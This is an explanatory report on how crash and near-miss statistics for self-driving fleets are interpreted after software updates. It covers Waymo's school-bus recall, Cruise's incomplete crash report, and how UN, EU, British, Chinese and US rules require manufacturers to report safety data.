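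### How much the old mileage still counts

Suppose the old version drove 50 million miles with ten serious crashes, or 0.2 per million miles, and the new version has driven 500,000 miles without one. By itself, the new record gives a 95% upper limit of about 6 serious crashes per million miles, thirty times the old rate. Analysts can lower that limit by using the old record, but every way of doing so requires an assumption about the update.

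| Use of the old record | Crashes counted | Million miles counted | 95% upper limit per million miles | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | The old version's risk is no guide to the new one's |
| Give it 10% weight | 1 | 5.5 | 0.86 | Ten old miles are worth one new mile |
| Pool all of it | 10 | 50.5 | 0.34 | The update did not change the risk |

Discarding the old record makes sense if the company has replaced its entire driving software, but it is far too pessimistic for a small correction. The fleet would need to drive 15 million miles without a crash to bring the upper limit down to 0.2 crashes per million miles, and at the old rate it would have three crashes on average over that distance. A company that updates its software every month might never show that any version was as safe as the first.

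Pooling is reasonable for an update that changes only the passengers' screens, but it can hide a serious problem when the update changes the driving software. If the new version had one crash in its first 500,000 miles, ten times the old rate, the pooled estimate would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22 crashes per million miles.

Analysts can give the crash record from before a software update partial weight instead of discarding it or counting it in full, but the crash records from before and after the update don't determine whether that weight should be 10% or 50%. To choose it, analysts could look at how much earlier updates changed the near-miss rate. The old record should get a lot of weight if the last ten updates each changed that rate by a few per cent, and much less if one of them doubled it.

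A single weight also suits gradual change better than the occasional bad update. Suppose 95% of updates leave the crash rate at 0.2 per million miles, and 5% introduce a fault that raises it to 4. After 500,000 miles without a crash, the probability that the new version has such a fault drops from 5% to 0.8%. If bad updates only double the rate, to 0.4, the probability drops only to 4.5%. A short crash-free period is therefore good evidence against a gross fault but almost no evidence against a doubling of the crash rate.

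Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used a conservative Bayesian method to apply winter driving data to summer, with the same software in both seasons. The method could also help re-estimate risk after a software change, with an assessor stating how confident she is that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. More driving with the old version can't remove her remaining doubt, just as more winter driving can't remove doubt about summer, so she needs tests and driving with the new version.

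Some evidence remains valid after any software update. How often cars encounter a lowered tail lift doesn't depend on their software, so analysts need new data only for the probability of detecting one late. Engineers can get some of that data by running the new perception software on old recordings, although this, like shadow mode, tests detection better than it tests braking.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows why it is risky to keep all the evidence about behaviour that an update was not meant to change. For example, if engineers rewrite the part of the software that predicts where other road users will go, they might assume that the car's record around stopped buses still applies.

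### How to tell whether a fix worked

In the tail-lift example, the company could compare near misses before and after the update, but seasonal differences might affect the result. Before Christmas, there are more deliveries, and more of them happen after dark. The company can avoid this problem with a concurrent comparison, running both versions in the same weeks and districts, in cars chosen at random. Suppose 500 updated cars have 2 near misses in 3,250 encounters with lowered lifts, while the other 1,500 cars have 20 in 9,750. If the fix did nothing, the updated cars would have two or fewer of those 22 near misses about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the company would be wise to wait for another month of data before calling the fault fixed.

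The comparison should use near misses per encounter with a lowered lift, because a car can drive thousands of miles on freeways without testing the fix. Analysts also need to count encounters the same way for both versions. If each car counts its own encounters and the updated cars recognise 20% more of the lifts they pass, their near-miss rate will seem to fall by 17% even if they have just as many near misses. Analysts can prevent this by running the same detector over stored recordings from both groups.

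A fix can also seem to work because engineers applied it where near misses had just been unusually high by chance. Suppose a company watches 200 districts that each average two near misses a month. By chance alone, about three districts will have six or more in a given month. If engineers adjust the map in those districts, near misses there will probably fall by more than two thirds the next month, even if the adjustment does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To allow for it, engineers can adjust the map in only some of the bad districts, chosen at random, and compare them with the bad districts they left unchanged.

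Finally, fixing one fault may cause other kinds of harm. Suppose the retrained network prevents 24 near misses a month at tail lifts, and one in 200 of these would have injured someone. The fix then prevents 0.12 injuries a month. But if it also causes 300 needless stops a month, and one in 2,000 leads to an injury when another vehicle hits the car from behind, the stops add 0.15 injuries a month. Overall, injuries rise by 0.03 a month, even though the tail-lift problem is fixed. The company would find this out only by comparing all types of injury, including those that seem unrelated to the fault.

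### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, causing the car to drive past to get out of the way.

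Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped for a bus but then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, and down the other side. It is unclear from Waymo's filing whether these were the same event. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought earlier incidents of this kind were very likely.

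The Austin school district also had video from cameras on its buses that film passing vehicles. By 20 November, it had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations in a period that began in May. Any violation before the August release must have had a cause other than the fault. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so other causes may also explain some of the later violations, or Waymo may not have known about all of them.

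In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in these events and found the fault. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo tested it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles. The new software gives staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of its way. The same release contained other improvements around school buses, so no one can tell from later results how much each change contributed.

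The staged release could show little about whether the correction worked. Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week, so it would expect only two or three in those 12 days across both versions of the software.

On 20 November, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to pause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

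Waymo has accepted restrictions in other cases while it worked on a correction. It suspended freeway driving in May 2026, and it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after the flooded-road fault, according to NHTSA (2026). After further incidents in construction zones, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). A pause during school-bus hours would have been narrower than the nationwide freeway halt, and it would have protected children until Waymo had better evidence that the November update worked.

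The violations continued. Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). A video from 19 December appears to show a Waymo slowing without fully stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it (The Independent, *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, 2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

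Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's counts are too small to show whether it had. There were 19 violations in about 13 weeks up to the district's letter and 5 in the eight weeks after it, so the weekly rate fell by more than half. But those eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If only five of them were school weeks, the rate fell by about a third, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about three times in ten.

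To measure the improvement properly, analysts need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every car, along with the software version involved in each incident and how Waymo had learned of the incident. The only figure Waymo has given publicly is thousands of school-bus encounters a week.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says he is confident that the cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. He also says that Austin once recorded over 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That figure covers all the city's traffic, so it can't be compared with Waymo's 24 without knowing how often each group encountered school buses. Even if Peña is right, the cars could still have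 a fault that the update failed to fix.

One violation after the update had a different cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

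The November correction was meant for cars that misclassified themselves as blocking a bus, so it did not address wrong answers from a human assistant. To prevent that error, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm the answer, or keep the car stopped for as long as it detects an extended stop arm. A simple count of violations would group the January case with the earlier ones and hide the need for a separate fix.

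In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that opening a query does not mean it has found that the update failed.

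The update may have had an effect even if most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, and 11 in the 19 weeks from then to the end of March. Most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have almost halved. Still, the later incidents show that the update did not end the violations, and Waymo had relied on it when it kept its cars running at school hours.

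Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. But several months of term without a violation would be very unlikely at a rate of around one per school week in Austin alone. If Waymo's record is complete, its later improvements probably achieved much more than the November update did. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, and the NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents.

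## What manufacturers report and who can check it

NHTSA had to ask Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered, because only Waymo could count them. Authorities that oversee automated fleets often depend on companies for evidence in this way. A company may have to recall its software or suspend its service if the evidence shows a safety problem, so it has a reason to report late, describe events favorably or leave something out.

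### Cruise's account of a crash

In October 2023, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise promptly reported a crash in San Francisco but left out that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. A human driver had hit the woman and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started a minimal risk manoeuvre by pulling over, which dragged her at up to 7 mph while she was trapped under the car.

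In a report that Cruise commissioned, the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that the company's staff learned of the dragging within hours. It also wrote that when they met officials the next day, they played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but connection problems interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits and said that Cruise had not shown it the end of the video, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

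An analyst who read only the first report would have blamed another driver for the crash, though the total number of crashes would have been right. But the report left out that the Cruise car had pulled over with a person underneath it. This pointed to a fault across the fleet, because any other Cruise car might have done the same. The company recalled 950 cars that November to correct the fault.

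Cruise's fines were small compared with what disclosure can cost. Suppose disclosing a fault costs a company $50 million in suspended service, and authorities discover one in five concealed faults. If discovery leads to the same suspension plus a fine, a company that cares only about money will disclose the fault only if the fine exceeds $200 million, since 0.2 × (50 + 200) = 50. Cruise lost far more through the suspension and the loss of trust than through the fines, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

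### What an authority needs to calculate a rate

To calculate a crash rate, an authority needs the miles driven as well as the crash reports, even if those reports are complete and honest. To notice a dangerous software update, it needs crashes and miles for each version. The rules that countries have adopted or planned differ in how much of this data they require.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

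In-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR) is the duty to watch an approved ADS in use and report specified events to authorities. In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules that contain this duty. Neither set binds manufacturers yet, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) may give the impression that they already apply.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the regulation on 30 July, giving them six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members object. It would enter into force on the date of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not start applying it on that date.

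Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical content but belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists twelve parties that voted for the regulation on 24 June, including the United States, China and the European Union. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote doesn't change any country's law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should then start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and any party that decides it can't must explain why.

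Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and ISMR than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). Authorities therefore have few results from fixed tests to fall back on if manufacturers' reports are poor.

Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", and their cars must carry a system that stores safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An annex to each text lists the reportable events by type of report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* includes a proposal, made while experts were drafting the guidance, to stop giving "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. The rationale was that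 the ADS doesn't cause every collision and can't avoid some, such as when somebody suddenly steps in front of the car. That is a fair point about blame, but manufacturers should still have to report collisions that they blame on others. In the Cruise crash, for example, another driver caused the first impact.

The experts also discussed a proposal from May 2026 under which a manufacturer would analyse every occurrence but, after an overall assessment of the consequences, could close one without making every correction it had identified (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). This makes sense, because a fix can cause more harm than the fault it removes. But an authority that sees only closed cases can't distinguish a careful decision from neglect, so it should also receive a list of the corrections the manufacturer decided against, with its reasons.

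### Gaps in the text and proposals to fill them

In October 2026, Britain sent the working group a long list of problems in the adopted texts (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The definition of a critical occurrence is inconsistent, the reporting templates lack some rows and classify damage in conflicting ways, and some units and calculations are undefined.

Undefined units can make reports useless for comparison. Suppose a manufacturer reports 12 unexpected stops per 1,000 hours, and its cars average 30 km/h. The cars cover 30,000 km in 1,000 hours, so the rate is 0.4 stops per 1,000 km. An authority that mistakes the 12 for stops per 1,000 km will overestimate the rate thirtyfold.

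Britain also points out that the rules don't provide for recording remote termination, in which someone outside the car disables the ADS until further notice. A company might do this to hundreds of cars at once after discovering a shared fault. Without a record of this, an investigator could mistake a deliberate shutdown for hundreds of separate failures.

At the same meeting, the European Commission proposed amendments, including one that would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. For a power cut like San Francisco's, a useful plan would specify when the company stops accepting trips, where the cars park, and who moves the ones that get stuck. The proposal's summary doesn't specify these details. Rehearsing with many cars would be the obvious way to check a plan, since a written promise to retrieve stuck cars gives little indication of how long that would take.

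The Commission also wants objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. These thresholds leave companies less room to describe a crash as minor, but they work better for collisions between vehicles than for collisions with people. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 20 km/h and they move on together, the car slows by only about 1 km/h. Rules that use delta-V therefore need a separate trigger for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.

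The Commission also proposes adding leading safety performance indicators to the reports. It tested possible indicators on SHRP2, a set of recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If an analyst picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identifies the crash 88% of the time and time to collision 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

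Crashes are so rare that an indicator with these scores could still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of crashes but goes off in 20% of normal clips, and one clip in 100,000 contains a crash. It will flag about 25,000 normal clips for each crash it catches. The indicators could still help authorities follow trends, but the test used human drivers and doesn't show that a fleet with more short gaps has more crashes.

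The Commission's October proposal would also explicitly link monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. This suggests that the adopted texts don't say clearly enough when bad results should put an approval in doubt. In April, by contrast, the Commission had proposed removing the word "expected" from an explanation of reportable occurrences, so that it wouldn't imply an obligation (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

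These are all still proposals. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), experts submitted a guidance document, which covers monitoring after deployment, to the forum's session of 16–20 November 2026, and the working group will discuss ISMR again at its December meeting in The Hague.

### The European Union

Since 2022, EU rules for fully automated vehicles have required manufacturers to notify authorities of serious collisions without delay and to report each year on a wider range of safety-relevant events, which can include emergency manoeuvres that prevented a crash. The yearly report must show that the system performs as well in use as it did in the assessment before approval, but the manufacturer selects the evidence and does the calculations. *In-service reporting* (2025), from the CCAM Taxonomy, a glossary for European research projects, likewise defines such reporting as data from the manufacturer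 that demonstrate the system's safety in the field.

Until this year, the scheme limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 cars each drive 50 miles a day, they cover about 27 million miles a year. They would have about 18 injury crashes at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, and a crash rate estimated from so few would have a margin of error of almost half its value. Authorities could make the estimate more precise by combining several years of data, but only if the software changed little over those years.

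The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to lift the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space and back at up to 30 km/h. Distance is a poor measure of exposure here, because a car that parks itself once a day and drives 200 metres each way covers less than 150 km a year. The authority should therefore ask for the number of parking trips.

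The amendment also covers manufacturers that don't operate the cars they build. Such a manufacturer must make arrangements, such as contracts, with the organisations that deploy its ADS so that its safety management still meets the requirements. A contract could give the manufacturer access to the operator's logs, complaints and records of calls for remote help. Without these records, the manufacturer could miss a problem and truthfully report that it knew of none.

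Checking individual cars after approval is harder. CERTAIN, a Commission-funded research project, is developing an in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR) system to do this. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes in-use safety assessment as conceptual and "not yet operational". CERTAIN has drawn up functional requirements with manufacturers and approval authorities, but in April it was still preparing its proposal for who should run the system.

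CERTAIN starts from the premise that ordinary periodic inspections don't suit automated driving. An inspector in a garage can measure a car's brakes but can't find out whether a recent software update made the car worse at recognising cyclists. Inspections could still help with faults in individual cars, such as a misaligned lidar, that don't show up in fleet averages.

### Great Britain and China

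Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor and report on how authorised vehicles perform. It also lets the government demand information from companies, and makes it a crime for them to withhold or falsify information that matters for safety. The penalties can be heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. These provisions address the kind of omission that followed the Cruise crash, and they expose individual managers to prosecution as well as companies to fines.

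The Act leaves the details to later regulations, and the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Those regulations will determine whether authorities receive mileage, near misses and software versions. TRL's framework would also have manufacturers immediately report any event that invalidates the safety case. A manufacturer might hesitate to declare its own safety case invalid, so its periodic reports would need enough detail for the regulator to notice the problem itself.

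China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative said in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)), so they may include a similar reporting duty. Authorities can't get fleet data under the standard until they apply it.

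### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies with automated driving systems (ADS) or Level 2 driver-assistance systems on the road to report certain crashes. According to a May 2026 NHTSA notice, these include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag or involve hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies must also report some less serious crashes if the car has an ADS, so analysts need to keep the data for the two kinds of system separate.

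The order is meant to help NHTSA identify crashes that need follow-up, and it does this reasonably well. But NHTSA receives no data on mileage or near misses under the order, so it can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

NHTSA also no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, or routine updates when they have nothing new to add. It expects these and its other changes to cut companies' reporting time from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. Much of the eliminated work was probably useless, but a month without a report can now mean that a company had no crashes, that its cars stayed in the depot, or that someone forgot to report. A monthly mileage figure, which IIHS has asked for, would take little time to report and make those months easier to interpret.

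The public has even less access. Hitch, a trade journalist, reports that the original 2021 order let companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA did not promise to agree. If it does, outside researchers can't link a crash to a software update, and they lose the descriptions that both IIHS and Jang used to judge how serious the crashes were.

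NHTSA's planned rule on ADS performance (RIN 2127-AM99) could set requirements for the cars. It would not solve the problem with the statistics unless it also required companies to report exposure. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on data monitoring and reporting, but companies can ignore it. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### California

California collects more data. Companies report crashes to the DMV, and those that carry paying passengers also send trip and mileage data to the utilities commission. The state can therefore calculate crash rates for its robotaxis. The commission also asks companies about cars that get stuck, which is how the public learned of the 1,593 stops during San Francisco's power outage.

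Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices come from outside the company, so they can reveal violations that the car didn't detect. But an officer has to see the violation, so a company will get more notices if its cars drive past police stations.

Garcia (2026) expects the process to affect how companies respond to crashes, report to regulators and handle civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Lawyers for an injured pedestrian may then obtain records that no authority had asked for. Such access helps only after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement may keep the records from the public.

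In 2025 the California DMV also proposed stricter rules for deployed cars. Its *Proposed Regulatory Text* extends the requirements for remote assistants in test programmes to cars in regular service. The *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the department revised its proposals after comments from manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. Better training for remote assistants might have prevented the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin, but a regulator that received only crash reports would still not learn of such errors.

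The table compares the main rules as they stood in November 2026.

| Rules | Status | What authorities receive | Can authorities calculate a crash rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Regulation 185 | Objection period until the end of January 2027 | Critical and significant occurrences, once it applies | Only with exposure in clearly defined units |
| European Union | In force | Serious collisions without delay, other safety events yearly | Only if the manufacturer supplies its exposure |
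| Great Britain | Act passed, full scheme planned for late 2027 | Depends on later regulations | Depends on later regulations |
| United States, federal order | In force | Crashes, with the software version | No, unless the company volunteers its mileage |
| California | In force | Crashes, police notices, and trips and miles for paid services | Yes, for robotaxis |
| China | Standard applies from July 2027 | Nothing under the standard yet | Not yet from data under the standard |

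### The incentive to look less closely

If authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, a company can look safer by detecting fewer near misses. Suppose company A has 100 near misses per million miles and detects 90% of them, while company B has 200 and detects 30%. A reports 90 and B reports 60, so B appears to be a third safer although its cars have twice as many near misses.

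If authorities punish companies for every near miss they report, companies have more reason to report fewer. A company could slightly raise the threshold of an event trigger and say this reduces false alarms, which might be partly true. To prevent this, authorities could set the thresholds themselves and ask companies to report any change. They could also compare the reports with an outside source, such as roadside cameras, to estimate the share of near misses that each company finds.

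Another approach is to make honest reporting less risky for those who report. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and this often protects them from a fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional. Similar protection might work for near misses, and the confidentiality rules that the Commission proposed for ISMR could support it. Such protection would be a bad idea for serious crashes, because people outside the company have been hurt in those and have a right to know why.

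### Raw data and independent audits

Even with unlimited access to raw data, no authority has the staff to check everything a large fleet records. A thousand cars that each record one gigabyte a second for ten hours a day would produce 36 million gigabytes daily. The recordings would also let the authority follow passengers to their homes.

Suppose auditors randomly pick 300 hard-braking events from the cars' continuous logs and check whether each one appears in the company's reports. If the company has left out 1% of such events, the auditors have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. The auditors must choose the events themselves, because a company would send its best-kept records.

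Such a sample would probably have missed what Cruise left out, because the omission concerned one crash. The authority therefore needs the complete recording of every crash with a serious injury, from well before the impact until the car is parked or switched off. It should keep its own copy so that it can still see the footage if a video call fails.

Companies could also change a log before an auditor asks for it. To make such changes detectable, each car could send the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of its log every day. This short code, calculated from the log, would reveal nothing about the passengers, but it would no longer match if someone later edited the log. This doesn't help if the car never recorded the event.

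Auditors also need to be financially independent of the company they audit. If the company chooses and pays them, it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. It would be better for the authority to assign the auditor and charge the company a fixed fee. The Commission has proposed common rules for auditing safety management, under which countries would recognise each other's certificates. This would spare manufacturers a lot of repeated work, but a careless audit in one country could then affect many others.

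Auditors will also find some systems harder to examine. Japan has raised this concern about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause, so a manufacturer's explanation of a near miss may be only a plausible guess. In such cases, the authority should give that explanation less weight than the next version's performance in the same situation.

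### What to publish

The public needs much less detail than an auditor. Monthly miles and crashes for each city and software version would let outsiders calculate rates and check the company's claims without revealing anyone's trips. Near misses by operating condition would be useful too, but some groups may be tiny. If a city had only one automated trip in snow at three in the morning, publishing its start and end would identify the passenger to anyone who knew her routine.

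Companies have a good claim to keep their source code and sensor designs secret, but a much weaker one for mileage and crash counts, which Waymo already publishes. Competitors can learn from software versions when a company changes its system, but a neutral code such as "version 14" would be enough to separate crashes before an update from those after it.

Publication also has a drawback, because newspapers may rank companies by raw counts, and the company that looks hardest for near misses may come last. Authorities could reduce this risk by publishing crashes alongside each company's mileage and keeping near misses confidential until companies measure them the same way. That would deprive outside researchers of early warnings, so authorities would have to analyse the near misses themselves and publish the findings.

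Someone also has to combine records across companies. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS separately from the car, so that one supplier could sell it to several manufacturers. An independent audit would then cover all of them at once, but Britain warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If three manufacturers use the same ADS and each has three unexplained stops in a month when it expected one, each could dismiss this as bad luck, since three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of months. Together they have nine stops when they expected three, and nine or more would occur by chance only about once in 260 months.
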